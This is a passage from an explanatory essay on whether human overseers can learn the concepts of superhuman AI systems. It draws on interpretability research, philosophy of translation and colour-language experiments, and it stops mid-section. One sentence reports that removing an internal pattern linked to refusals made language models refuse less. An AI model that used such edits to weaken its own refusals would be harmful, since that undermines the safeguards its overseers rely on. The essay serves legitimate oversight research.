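# Can the concepts of superhuman AI systems be conveyed to human overseers?

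## What it would mean to convey a machine's concept to a person

A superhuman AI system is one that outperforms the best people at some task. The task may be narrow, such as chess, Go or poker, where programs have outplayed the strongest human players for years. Engineers set up a training procedure that adjusts the system until it does well, rather than writing its knowledge into it themselves. They can therefore see that it succeeds without being able to say what it responds to.

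The best-known case is from 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game surprised both Lee and the commentators, and AlphaGo won the game. People could see afterwards that the move was strong, but they still didn't know the general idea behind it, if there was one, which would have told them when to play similar moves.

In Go this hardly matters for safety, because the score shows who was right. It matters a good deal when someone has to approve a system's decision before the results are in, or when bad results would be hard to notice. An overseer is someone responsible for judging whether a system's behaviour and reasons are acceptable, and those reasons may depend on concepts the overseer does not have. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research into the workings of neural networks,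 uses the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models do and what people understand about how they do it, and warns that this gap may widen as models grow. Whether people can close it depends partly on whether they can learn the concepts they lack.

### Concepts in people and in networks

A concept is a reusable way of grouping cases that helps its holder predict, decide or explain. Someone with the concept *ripe* can choose a pear in a shop and guess which of the others will soon spoil. Remembering that one particular pear tasted good is not a concept, because the memory doesn't help with judging other pears. A conceptual scheme is the whole set of concepts that a person, community or system uses to sort the world.

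Researchers who look for concepts inside machines use similar definitions. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted ideas from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. Their paper, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, defines a concept as "a unit of knowledge". It is knowledge because it helps with some task, and a unit because it contains nothing irrelevant. For example, a person who has grasped the concept of a beak can find the beak on a bird. Barez and colleagues add that a concept need not have a natural human description. A definition that required one would rule out concepts that only a machine has.

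It is less obvious how a network could have a concept. While a neural network processes an input, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations. A representation is the pattern of internal values by which a network, or a brain, encodes an input, but not every pattern counts as a representation. A toy network with ten internal values, each on or off, has 1,024 possible states, and the number of ways to split those states into two groups has more than 300 digits. Nearly all of these splits are arbitrary. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls a pattern a representation only if it tracks some regularity across many contexts and plays a reproducible part in what the network computes. The paper cites a pattern in language models linked to refusing requests. The models refused much less often when experimenters removed this pattern, and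 more often when they added it.

### Two overlapping sets

Been Kim of Google DeepMind gave the field its standard picture of the problem in a 2022 talk at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022) reports that Kim described what people can represent and what machines can represent as two partly overlapping spaces. Later papers call the human space H and the machine space M.

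The overlap contains concepts that both humans and machines have. Kim's team found familiar chess concepts there, such as whether a player can capture the queen, when they examined AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself and never saw a human game. The human-only region contains concepts that machines lack. In a later talk, *Alignment and Interpretability*, Kim worries that these may include values that people care about but cannot yet express to a machine. The remaining region, written M−H for "machine minus human", contains concepts that a machine uses but no human yet has. Kim places move 37 there and expects much of the machine behaviour that surprises people to come from this region too.

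That placement is a guess. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, write only that AlphaGo "may have had" a general concept behind the move. Schut and colleagues list computing power as one source of superhuman play, alongside new ways of reasoning over existing knowledge and knowledge that people do not possess. A program that examines enormous numbers of continuations might find a brilliant move with no reusable idea behind it to teach. Superhuman performance is therefore a reason to look for machine-only concepts, but it does not prove that any exist.

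The picture also makes the borders look sharper than they are. H belongs to nobody in particular: a grandmaster's concepts are not a beginner's, and Kim points out that good doctors disagree with one another about where the frontier of their field lies. Nor is the overlap as safe as it looks. Hewitt and colleagues discuss a single value inside a network that rose and fell with the emotional tone of a text, which researchers named the "sentiment neuron". The name invites people to assume that the network's grouping matches theirs, when the two probably come apart in cases nobody has checked. (Pierucci and colleagues draw the diagram differently, with H wholly inside M. Their H covers only the part of a given model that people can interpret, so concepts that only humans have drop out of view.)

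Nobody knows how many concepts machines have that humans lack. Most tools for examining networks search for categories that people have already named, and Pierucci and colleagues argue that the results are therefore not a full count of what models contain. If researchers mostly find human concepts inside machines, this may be mainly because they search for human concepts. Barez and colleagues describe the concepts that fit no human category as underexplored.

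### A missing word, a missing concept, a missing capacity

Being outside H can mean several things, and they call for different remedies.

Sometimes a person has the concept and lacks only a word for it. Kim's example is the Korean *jeong*, an affection between liking and love that is never romantic and develops only over time. Plenty of English speakers have felt something like this for an old neighbour. They can borrow the Korean word, much as Hewitt and colleagues propose coining new words for the concepts of machines. Hewitt and colleagues ask the reader to imagine doing without the word "house" and describing the thing afresh each time. Every conversation would be slower, and nobody could go on to form "houseboat" or "courthouse". But Kim says that a foreigner would have to learn a lot about Korean culture to truly understand *jeong*, so the English speaker starts with only a rough version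 of the concept.

In other cases the person lacks the concept but could learn it. For example, a child who sorts objects into heavy and light may believe that heavy things sink and light things float. Then the child sees a log float and a pin sink. No way of redrawing the line between heavy and light will explain both, but the concept of density will. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) describes such cases mathematically, as ones where a concept that someone has not yet noticed forces the known concepts into relations that cannot all hold at once. The paper reports detecting such contradictions in the representations of large models. This is encouraging for overseers because it suggests that there can be signs they are missing a concept before they know what the concept is.

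How hard such a concept is to learn depends on what the learner already knows. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) borrows an idea from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that people learn best on tasks slightly beyond what they can do alone, with someone to guide them. A child who understands weight and size is one step from understanding density. A machine's concept might be one step from what a grandmaster knows and twenty from what a casual player knows, so whether people can learn it often depends on which people are being taught.

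Sometimes a person lacks the capacity to grasp a concept. Someone with red-green colour blindness can learn the word "red" and that tomatoes turn red as they ripen, but no teaching will let them sort tomatoes by colour at a glance. For machine concepts, the likelier limits are those listed in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), which include memory, processing power and attention. Suppose a system groups patients by the joint values of three hundred measurements, and no shorter rule gives the same groups. A doctor could use a computer to check which group any patient belongs to and still never grasp the grouping. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term "alien concepts" only for concepts that nobody can effectively translate into human terms, however good the explanation.

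Pierucci and colleagues offer a counting argument that bears on whether trained systems rely on alien concepts. Every description that people can write down is a finite string of symbols, and there are only as many such strings as there are whole numbers. If a network's internal values could vary continuously, the possible groupings of its states would form a strictly larger infinity, so some groupings would have no description at all. A real network has a finite number of states, so the argument shows only that some groupings have no description short enough to be useful. The mathematics is sound, but it covers every possible grouping, including absurd ones, and Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that experiments are needed to find out whether a trained model uses any of the indescribable ones. Ayonrinde and Jaburi state the opposite hope as a conjecture, the "Principle of Explanatory Optimism".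 In its strong form, people can understand everything important to the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligences, given enough time, good explanations and aids such as external memory. In its weak form, they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give no argument that either form is true and leave the matter to later work.

A lesson can fail because the learner lacks the capacity for a concept or only because they haven't acquired it yet, and an observer may not be able to tell which. A failed lesson therefore proves very little, since a better teacher or diagram might have worked, and a single success would prove that the concept was learnable. Claims that some machine concept lies beyond people altogether deserve suspicion for this reason, as does wording that doesn't separate the two cases. For example, Pierucci and colleagues write of distinctions for which "no adequate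 concept exists within the human conceptual repertoire", which could mean concepts that people could acquire next year or concepts they never could.

### Pointing, recognition, use and explanation

"Conveying" is an equally loose word, so it helps to distinguish four levels. The chiffchaff and the willow warbler, two small, greenish European birds that are very much alike, illustrate them well.

A guide tells a beginner that the bird in the birch is a willow warbler. The beginner can now refer to the species, look it up and ask the guide how many there were today, but still can't tell one from a chiffchaff. This is *pointing*. With a network, the pointer may be a set of coordinates or a procedure that isolates one internal pattern. Pierucci and colleagues call this "designation" and distinguish it from interpretation. Pointing is useful on its own because researchers can measure when the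 pattern is active and see what happens when they change it, even if they don't know what it means.

After some weeks the beginner can correctly name new birds, which is *recognition*. The birds have to be new because the beginner could name the old ones from memory. Kim makes the same point about teaching mathematics, where you find out whether students have learned something by setting them a problem they have not seen. Recognition does not require words, and many birdwatchers who name a bird correctly struggle to say how they knew.

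*Use* means acting on the concept. The birdwatcher takes over the reserve's willow warbler count and decides which patches of scrub to leave uncut for nesting. Schut and colleagues set roughly this standard, counting a concept as transferred when it helps the recipient solve a task. They also note that their chess concepts are hard to label without oversimplifying, so a person may be able to use a concept even with only a poor description of it.

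At the level of *explanation*, the birdwatcher can say why the distinction holds and can test claims made with it. Willow warblers have longer wingtips than chiffchaffs, which suits a bird that winters south of the Sahara. Many chiffchaffs fly no farther than the Mediterranean, and some stay in Britain. If the guide reports a willow warbler in a London garden in January, a pupil who can explain the difference will ask to see a photograph, while one who has learned only to agree with the guide will write the sighting down. An overseer is often in the pupil's position, because the system being overseen is usually also the source of the lessons, and someone trained only to match its answers will match its mistakes too.

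People do not have to reach the levels in order. For example, a person can learn the facts about wings and migration from a book and still fail to pick out the bird in the tree.

### Whether the word matters

Several of these distinctions assume that having a concept and having a word for it are separate things, which some people have denied. Linguistic relativity is the thesis that the language people speak influences how they think. It is often called the "Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis", after the American linguists Edward Sapir and Benjamin Lee Whorf, though the two never put forward a joint hypothesis and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Whorfianism* calls the name "largely infelicitous". *How Language Influences Conceptualization* (Štrkalj Despot, 2021) states the strong form of the thesis as the claim that linguistic categories entirely determine human thought. Few linguists now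 defend this form. In the weak form, language makes some distinctions easier to notice or remember, but speakers can still think beyond it.

If the strong form were true, an overseer whose language had no word for a machine's concept could not think about that concept at all, and would have to learn new vocabulary before any teaching could begin. If only the weak form is true, people can learn a concept from examples without a word for it, though having the word may help them learn it faster or remember it more easily.

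People who want a shared language with machines draw on this debate, sometimes in passing. In the abstract for the 2022 ICLR talk *Beyond interpretability*, Kim argues that because human language shapes human thinking, a language for talking with AI will shape people as well. Hewitt and colleagues open with Wittgenstein's line that the limits of one's language are the limits of one's world, but their case requires a much weaker claim. They grant that ordinary words may be able to describe any concept, though the description would be long and cumbersome. Pierucci and colleagues likewise treat having a word for something and having a representation of it as separate properties, and mention that Russian makes speakers choose between a lighter and a darker blue where English has a single word.

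Experimenters can measure whether, and how much, a missing word holds a person back by comparing speakers of different languages or by teaching people new categories with and without names. The results are direct evidence about missing words and some evidence about missing concepts. They reveal little about missing capacities, because everyone in these experiments has a human brain. Korean and English speakers also have families and want to survive, which Kim gives as examples of the common ground that people and machines lack. Adults can learn a distinction that children elsewhere pick up without effort. This is some evidence that people could learn a machine's concepts, but failure would have been stronger evidence that they could not, because the teacher and pupil already had so much in common.

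## Philosophical arguments about translating between conceptual schemes

In the second half of the twentieth century, several philosophers asked how much two conceptual schemes can differ, and whether someone who holds one can come to understand the other. Their examples were mostly foreign languages and abandoned scientific theories, so both parties were human. The debate gradually produced the distinction that matters most for overseers, between translating a concept and learning it. Translating a concept means expressing it in vocabulary one already has, and people may be able to learn concepts they cannot translate.

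### Quine's rabbit

In *Word and Object* (1960), the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist among people whose language no outsider has ever learned. The linguist has no interpreter and can observe only the speakers' behavior and surroundings. A rabbit runs past, someone says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit" as a first guess.

To test the guess, the linguist has to ask "Gavagai?" in various situations and see whether people agree, which requires first working out how they say yes. Suppose the two usual answers sound like "evet" and "yok". The linguist can repeat people's own remarks back to them, and if they mostly reply "evet", that is probably the word for yes. After asking "Gavagai?" about many rabbits and many other things, the linguist finds that people accept the word in just those situations where an English speaker would accept "rabbit".

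Quine argues that this still doesn't settle what the word refers to. Wherever there is a rabbit, there is also a brief stage in a rabbit's life and a collection of attached rabbit parts, so anyone who points to one of these points to all of them. One rabbit passes through many stages, so the linguist could point twice and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that, but the linguist has to translate "the same" too. The encyclopedia entry *Quine Willard van Orman* explains that a rival linguist could take the question to be whether this is a rabbit stage of the same series as that one, and the speakers' answers would fit both translations. Each linguist can protect an odd translation of one word by adjusting the translations of others.

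Quine's thesis of the *indeterminacy of translation* is that two complete translation manuals could both fit everything the speakers of a language would ever say and still be incompatible. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, the thesis implies that there is "no fact of the matter" about which translation is correct. *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013) recalls his example from a real language, Japanese. When Japanese speakers count oxen, they add a small word, a classifier, to the number. A grammarian can treat the classifier as part of the number, so that the phrase means "five oxen", or can treat the noun as a word like "cattle", so that it means "five head of cattle". Quine held that neither account is right or wrong.

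An overseer can probably tolerate Quine's indeterminacy of translation. His rival manuals give the same predictions of what speakers will say in every possible situation, so choosing the "wrong" one never leads to a surprise. Ordinary mistranslations are more dangerous. If a linguist translates "gavagai" as "rabbit" but the word also covers hares, the error stays hidden until a hare runs past and a speaker calls it "gavagai". The name "sentiment neuron" could be wrong in the same way, though more testing can reduce that risk.

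### Davidson on schemes that nobody could translate

Unlike Quine, who found too many possible translations, some philosophers feared that there might be none. Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argued that the idea of a completely untranslatable conceptual scheme makes no sense.

Davidson begins by associating conceptual schemes with languages. Speakers of two languages share a scheme if someone can translate between them, so nobody could translate between languages with different schemes. Davidson thinks that if nobody could translate any significant part of some noises into English, nobody would have any reason to regard them as speech, but he wants an argument for this.

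People who believe in alternative conceptual schemes usually say either that a scheme organises the world or that it fits the evidence. Davidson first considers organising. Someone asked to organise a closet would arrange the shoes and shirts in it, but would be baffled if told to organise the closet and not its contents. Similarly, a language can organise the world or experience only by sorting particular things, such as lost buttons and stubbed toes. Anyone who says that a language sorts these things has already picked them out in familiar terms, so that language must be much like their own.

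Davidson next argues that fitting all the possible evidence just means being true. An alternative scheme would then be a language whose sentences are largely true but which nobody can translate. Davidson relies on the logician Alfred Tarski's test for theories of truth. A theory passes only if it yields, for every sentence of a language, a statement such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white", where the last three words translate the German sentence. If the best available account of truth depends on translation in this way, nobody has a clear idea of what it would mean for a language to be true and wholly untranslatable.

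Davidson also considers whether a chain of translations could lead to an untranslatable language. Perhaps English speakers can translate Saturnian and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. Davidson asks how English speakers would know that the Saturnian was translating Plutonian rather than doing something else. Overseers face this question in practice when they ask one AI system to explain the concepts of a more capable one.

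Davidson accepts that translation can partly fail, as when one language has a word for a group of things that no word or phrase in another language picks out. People can describe such a gap because they agree on most of what surrounds it, including which objects are there to group. But he denies that such gaps ever amount to a different conceptual scheme. To interpret people at all, we have to assume that they are right about most things, a policy known as the principle of charity. Suppose a friend watches a ketch sail by and says, "Look at that handsome yawl." (The two boats differ mainly in the position of the smaller mast.) The friend may have misjudged the boat or may use the word "yawl" differently. If the friend had a clear view, the second explanation is more plausible, but Davidson holds that no general principle can settle whether the difference is in belief or in concepts.

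Davidson's argument that translation cannot fail completely applies only partly to machines. He holds that only translation could show that an alien's noises are speech, let alone that they are true. No one had to translate anything to see from AlphaGo's wins that it was doing something right. Davidson could fairly reply that people and AlphaGo share the board and the rules, so any failure of understanding is only partial. But partial failures are the kind overseers have to worry about, and his argument does not limit their number or importance.

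Charity is also risky for an overseer, because someone who assumes that a system is right about most things may mistake its errors for unfamiliar concepts. Sankey (1991), in *Incommensurability, Translation and Understanding*, points out that good scientific theories have repeatedly turned out to be false. Sankey suggests a milder form of charity, in which people who study a past scientist assume only that the scientist's beliefs were coherent and responded to the evidence of the time. An overseer would need to check whether even these assumptions hold for a machine.

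### Kuhn and the language of phlogiston

Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, encountered the problem of translating between theories when he found passages in old scientific texts that made no sense to him. In 1962 Kuhn and the philosopher Paul Feyerabend both described some successive scientific theories as "incommensurable". Kuhn recalls in *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability* (1983) that they meant nobody could define all the terms of one theory in the vocabulary of the other. Kindi writes in *A Reconsideration of the Relation Between Kuhnian Incommensurability and Translation* (2019) that before 1962 people had supposed that scientific texts, unlike literature, were easy to translate.

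Kuhn's early writing described scientists as working in "a different world" after a revolution, and many readers took this to mean that supporters of the old and new theories could not communicate. Sankey (1993), in *Kuhn's Changing Concept of Incommensurability*, traces how the claim narrowed over the next twenty years. In the later version, most words mean the same in both theories, and translation fails only for a small cluster of terms that get their meaning from one another. McDowell (2025) argues that Kuhn's claim was always limited to some terms and that the later version doesn't weaken it. Incommensurable theories can still be compared, just as the side and diagonal of a square can be compared as precisely as anyone likes, even though no unit of length fits a whole number of times into both.

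The standard example is phlogiston. Many eighteenth-century chemists held that everything that burns contains this substance and releases it when burning. They classed it as a "principle", a constituent that gives a body its properties, in this case the ability to burn. In their view, a candle in a closed jar goes out because the air can absorb only so much phlogiston. They thought that heating a metal drives out its phlogiston and leaves a simpler substance, the calx, and that heating the calx with charcoal puts the phlogiston back and restores the metal. Antoine Lavoisier's oxygen theory reversed this account, holding that a burning substance takes oxygen from the air and that a calx is a metal with oxygen added.

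Sankey's *Translation Failure Between Theories* explains why "phlogiston" can't be translated as "what a burning thing gives off". Lavoisier also believed that burning released something, a "matter of heat" called caloric, but he thought it came out of the oxygen gas. The phlogiston chemists meant a substance already inside the burning body, whose escape was the burning, and Lavoisier's theory has no substance with that role.

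"Dephlogisticated air" looks easier to translate, because Joseph Priestley used the term for a gas he had collected. He produced it by heating the red calx of mercury with a burning lens, and found that it was good to breathe and that things burned better in it than in common air. Since the calx had turned into metal, Priestley reasoned that it must have taken up phlogiston, and that the gas was air that had lost its phlogiston. On his account, things burned so well in the gas because it had plenty of room for more phlogiston. Lavoisier named the same gas oxygen.

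If a translator writes "oxygen" wherever Priestley wrote "dephlogisticated air", the translation refers to the right gas, but Priestley's reasoning no longer makes sense, because it depends on the gas being air with phlogiston removed. The philosopher Philip Kitcher proposed translating case by case, using "oxygen" where Priestley refers to the gas in the jar and a phrase about missing phlogiston where he is theorising. Sankey objects that this splits a single concept. A French translator can render "bank" sometimes as *rive* and sometimes as *banque* because the English word has two unrelated meanings, whereas Priestley used "dephlogisticated air" with one meaning throughout and believed that the jar contained what he was describing.

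Yet a reader who has followed the story this far partly understands what phlogiston was supposed to be. On Kuhn's account, such a reader has begun to learn a language. "Phlogiston", "principle" and the old sense of "element" have to be learned together, and someone who has learned them can follow Priestley's reasoning even if they can't restate it in modern chemical terms. Hasok Chang's *The Hidden History of Phlogiston* stresses that the concept had detailed links to what chemists saw and did in the laboratory, so a student can learn when to apply it while thinking the theory false. An overseer needs to be able to learn a machine's concepts in the same way, because some of them may be wrong.

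Hilary Putnam thought this position refuted itself. If Galileo's notions were incommensurable with modern ones, Putnam wrote, it would be "totally incoherent" to describe them at length. Kuhn and Feyerabend replied that learning a language is not the same as translating from it, and Sankey defends them. Understanding a language doesn't require relating it to another one, as translation does. Small children learn their first language with no other to translate it into, and fully bilingual people can follow either of their languages without translating it into the other.

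Kuhn's *Dubbing and Redubbing* describes such learning for "force", "mass" and "weight" in Newton's physics. Students first need many other words, for objects, positions, speeds and accelerations. After that, definitions help very little. Teachers show or describe situations to which a word applies, and similar-looking ones to which it doesn't. Students who think of a falling stone as moving freely have to accept that a force acts on it, and that a body needs no force to keep moving at constant speed in a straight line. Kuhn remembered a lecture demonstration with a block of ice sliding on a sheet of glass. Teachers present the examples with laws such as "force equals mass times acceleration", which teach students how to use the words and how the world behaves at the same time. Different students may meet different examples and still end up using the words alike.

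If machine concepts come in similar clusters, coining a name for one of them will do little by itself to convey it. The learner would also need to know the related concepts, examples that do and don't fall under the concept, and the regularities that involve it.

Some of the dispute is about the word "translation". In a 1988 paper defending Kuhn's position, the developmental psychologist Susan Carey considered how a translator could handle the old word "principle". She argued that keeping the word and adding an explanatory note would be teaching the reader new language, and that using different modern words in different passages would produce a text that makes no sense as a whole. Edward, in *Translation, history of science, and items not on the menu*, replies that no relevant notion of translation excludes both methods. A disjointed text can succeed if translating means expressing the same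 propositions, and the note succeeds if it means helping two rivals understand each other well enough to try to settle their disagreement. Overseers mainly need that kind of understanding, so a good lesson is enough for them whether or not it counts as translation.

Kuhn gives less support for his optimism about learning another language than for his case against translation. He writes that anyone can, with enough imagination and effort, understand whatever people can say in another language, but he calls this an assumption. The support for it comes from historians and students, who have the same senses as Priestley and Newton and share most of their vocabulary. People and machines don't share this kind of common ground.

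### Whether anyone can learn a truly new concept

Kuhn's position requires that people can learn some concepts they cannot yet express. Two well-known arguments rule out such concepts. One implies that everything is already expressible, and the other implies that new concepts cannot be learned.

The first comes from the philosopher of language Jerrold Katz, whose *effability principle* holds that every thought can be expressed in some sentence of any natural language. If that is right, anyone who understands Priestley can think what Priestley thought, and can therefore say it in modern English. Sankey answers that whether the principle holds depends on what counts as English. If the language has a fixed vocabulary, the principle may be false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, Kuhn came to think that certain statements become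 possible only once a theory has been introduced, and are nonsense in the older vocabulary. If speakers may add new words, Sankey accepts the principle but calls the concession "entirely trivial". English can express any thought once someone has added the words for it, but people still have to learn what those words mean.

The principle guarantees even less for machines, because Katz was concerned with thoughts that people can have, and it is in doubt whether people can have a machine's thoughts. It also doesn't guarantee that the sentence will be short enough to be useful.

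The second argument is from *The Language of Thought* (1975) by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose an experimenter sorts cards into two piles and a learner has to work out the rule. The learner guesses that the left-hand pile is for cards that are red or square, and checks the guess against more cards. Fodor held that all concept learning works this way, by forming and testing hypotheses. But to form the hypothesis "red or square", the learner must already be able to think of cards as red or square. The learner therefore either already had the concept or built it from existing ones, so learning never lets anyone think something they previously could not. For example, a learner whose thoughts had no equivalent of "all" could never correctly guess what "all" means. Fodor allowed that people might become able to think new things in other ways, such as when the brain matures, but he would not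 call that learning.

Fodor later argued that most of the concepts behind everyday words are innate, because few of them can be defined in simpler terms. Critics point out that this would make the concept of a carburettor innate.

Carey's main answer, in *The Origin of Concepts* (2009), rejects the claim that a learner has to begin with a meaningful hypothesis. A learner can start with *placeholder* symbols, which are related to one another but have little or no meaning yet. For instance, children recite "one, two, three, four, five" as a rhyme well before they can use the later words to count. They slowly attach the first few words to small groups of things. Then they notice that each step along the list corresponds to one more thing, and extend this pattern to the rest of the list. Carey argues that this process, which she calls bootstrapping, gives children a concept of number that nothing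 in their earlier thinking could express.

Carey finds it in science lessons as well. Children who confuse weight with density can work with a diagram in which boxes stand for size and dots for weight. They learn to reason about the number of dots per box, which is easy to see, and then apply that reasoning to wood and steel. Kuhn's physics students do something similar when they memorise "force equals mass times acceleration" before they fully understand any of the three terms.

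Fodor objected that a child who notices that the next word means one more thing is already forming a hypothesis, and must have the means to think it. The psychologist Lance Rips and colleagues added in 2006 that the child's evidence fits both the ordinary numbers and a system that starts again from the beginning after some number the child hasn't reached. Carey's account therefore still has to explain what leads children to the ordinary numbers.

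Even if Fodor is right, his argument has limited consequences for oversight. People who can't reason about density do learn to reason about it well, and Fodor can only reply that they had the resources for it from the start. In that case they might also have the resources for a machine's concept, and his argument gives no way to tell in advance whether they do or which lessons will fail. Carey's account at least suggests how to design a lesson, by giving people symbols whose relations they can work with before they know what the symbols stand for. It also implies that a learner will go through a period of reciting all the right sentences without understanding them. An examiner who asks only for those sentences would pass that learner.

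### Whether human minds have limits

Some philosophers think that people could not learn certain concepts however well they were taught. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel imagined people whose minds never develop beyond the age of nine. They can talk and know a lot about the world, but they can't understand Maxwell's equations or Gödel's theorem. If one of them argued, as Davidson did, that nobody can make sense of concepts radically different from their own, they would be wrong. Nagel suggests that ordinary adults may be similarly limited compared with some higher kind of mind. The example shows that even if Davidson's conclusion is correct about what people can judge, it doesn't settle which concepts exist.

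In "Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?" (1989), Colin McGinn called a mind *cognitively closed* to something if its ways of forming concepts don't allow it to grasp that thing. A monkey can grasp some things that a rat can't, and people can grasp some things that a monkey can't. McGinn suspected that people are cognitively closed to whatever links the brain to consciousness. They observe experiences only through introspection and neurons only by examining brains, and he argued that no concept developed from either source would explain the link. The link itself might be nothing extraordinary, and a different kind of mind might understand it easily.

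In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that people are "universal explainers", who can understand anything that anyone can explain. By a result in the theory of computation, any general-purpose computer can carry out any computation that another can, given enough time and memory. A person with a pencil and enough paper can follow the same steps. Deutsch regards thinking as a kind of computation, so he concludes that a superior mind could only be faster or have more memory, and that people can make up for both with tools.

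The weak step in this argument is from carrying out a computation to understanding it. A language model with a billion parameters performs roughly two billion multiplications and additions for each word or piece of a word it produces. Someone who did one of these every second without stopping would need about 63 years. They would then have the model's next word but no better idea of what the model had responded to. Deutsch agrees that following rules is not explaining, and attributes explanation to human creativity, the ability to guess and then criticise the guesses. His conclusion therefore depends on that creativity having no bounds, which the theory of computation does not show. The best evidence that it has none is how much science has explained so far, but that record would look good either way, because nobody can list the concepts that people have failed to think of. McGinn's evidence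 that human understanding is limited is no better, since a problem that philosophers have failed to solve for centuries may still have a solution they can understand.

Both sides could also be right about different cases. Deutsch's claim covers only what has an explanation. A network might group its inputs in a way that has no real explanation, as in the earlier example of grouping patients by three hundred measurements, and a universal explainer would then have nothing to understand.

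Even if Deutsch is right and a good explanation of a system's decision exists, an overseer may not have time to learn it. If the explanation depends on forty unfamiliar concepts, each building on the one before, and a capable learner needs a week for each, the overseer will understand the decision in about nine months. If the decision is due on Friday, those concepts are in effect closed to the overseer. Written notes would help the overseer remember earlier lessons, but someone still has to see how the concepts relate to one another, and experimenters have found that people can relate only a few variables at a time.

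If humans could learn a system's concepts given unlimited time, that would help an institution more than an individual. A regulator could start training specialists years before it needs them, as medical schools do, so an explanation that takes nine months to learn would be manageable. But this works only if the concepts last. If a developer replaces the system every few months and the new network groups things differently, the specialists may have to start again before they finish the first course.

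## Experiments with speakers of different languages: colour, number and space

The philosophers worked mostly from old scientific texts and imaginary tribes. Psychologists and linguists have instead tested what real people can see, remember and learn when their language lacks a word that other languages have. Most of this work concerns colour, number and space, where an experimenter can check an answer without relying on anyone's vocabulary; the number of nuts on a tray, for example, is the same whatever people call it.

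The strong form of linguistic relativity predicts that people without a word for a category will fail every task that depends on it, while the weak form predicts only slower answers or poorer memory.

### Colour

In *Basic Color Terms* (1969), the anthropologists Brent Berlin and Paul Kay asked speakers of twenty languages which chips on a large colour chart each of their colour words covered, and which chip was its best example. They added written reports on 78 other languages. The languages had from two to eleven basic colour words, but the best examples clustered in much the same places on the chart, and languages seemed to gain words in a partly fixed order. Languages with two words separate dark from light, the third word is for red, and words for pink and orange come late. The evidence was thin, because many of the twenty languages were represented by only one speaker, often someone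 who lived near San Francisco and also spoke English. Kay and others later surveyed 110 unwritten languages, interviewing about 25 speakers of most of them, and found similar clusters.

The psychologist Eleanor Heider, who later published as Eleanor Rosch, wanted to know whether people still find the same colours special when they have no words for them. In 1972 she reported on the Dani of highland New Guinea, who have just two basic colour words. Volunteers looked at one colour chip for five seconds, waited half a minute and then tried to find it among 160 others. The Dani made more mistakes than Americans, but both groups remembered a typical red or blue better than an in-between shade. Heider also taught Dani volunteers names for several colours. They learned the names of typical colours faster, and after some days of practice they could name a whole set without a mistake.

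Debi Roberson, Ian Davies and Jules Davidoff got a different result in 2000 when they tested the Berinmo of Papua New Guinea, who have five basic colour words. The Berinmo also seemed to remember typical colours better, but they tended to choose chips of those colours whether or not they had seen them, and correcting for this removed the advantage. Their word *nol* covers green, blue and some purple, while *wor* covers yellow, orange and brown, and the line between the two runs through colours that English speakers call green. Berinmo speakers were better at distinguishing remembered colours on opposite sides of that line, but had no such advantage between blue and green. English speakers showed the reverse pattern. The researchers also taught both groups to sort chips into two piles, and the Berinmo learned to separate blue from green no faster than they learned to divide the greens at an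 arbitrary point.

People in a colour-memory task may be remembering a colour's name rather than the colour itself. Kay and Willett Kempton had shown in 1984 that names can influence even direct comparisons of colours. They tested speakers of English and of Tarahumara, a language of northern Mexico that has one word for green and blue. Each person saw three chips from around the boundary between green and blue and said which was most different from the other two. English speakers nearly always picked the chip with a different English name, even when another chip was further away in colour, and Tarahumara speakers did not. Kay and Kempton then covered the chips so that only two were visible at a time, and had English speakers agree that the middle chip was greener than one neighbour and bluer than the other. Because the middle chip now had both names, the English speakers could not use names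 to choose, and their bias disappeared.

The best-known attempt to rule out both memory and guesswork tested Russian speakers, who have to choose between *goluboy* for lighter blues and *siniy* for darker ones. In *Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination*, Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues (2007) showed people three blue squares and asked which of the bottom two matched the top one. The squares stayed in view until the person answered. The 21 Russian speakers in the analysis took an average of 1,164 milliseconds when two similar shades had different names, compared with 1,288 when they had the same name. The 21 English speakers showed no reliable difference, although they drew the line between "light blue" and "dark blue" in almost exactly the same place.

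In another round, people silently repeated an eight-digit number while they judged the colours, which kept their inner speech busy. Psychologists call this verbal interference. It removed the Russian speakers' advantage, but remembering a pattern of black squares, which was about equally hard, did not. If years of speaking Russian had permanently sharpened their eyesight at the boundary, repeating digits should have made no difference. Winawer and colleagues concluded that people use words while making the judgement. However, the advantage was only about an eighth of a second, and there was none for shades further apart.

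Even that eighth of a second may not be an effect of language. Martinovic, Paramei and MacInnes (2020), in *Russian blues reveal the limits of language influencing colour discrimination*, repeated the task with 40 trials for each pair of colours instead of the original four. They found no advantage at the boundary among 17 Russian speakers in Aberdeen or another 20 in Moscow. In Aberdeen, people took longer to tell darker blues apart. Such differences tend to be larger in people who respond slowly, and the Russian speakers in 2007 were slower overall than the English speakers, so their slow answers to dark pairs could have been mistaken for an effect of Russian words. The Aberdeen experiment was not an exact repeat, because the monitor could not display five of the original twenty shades. A small advantage at the boundary also reappeared in the Aberdeen data when a follow-up analysis kept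 the slowest answers and used the same boundary for everyone.

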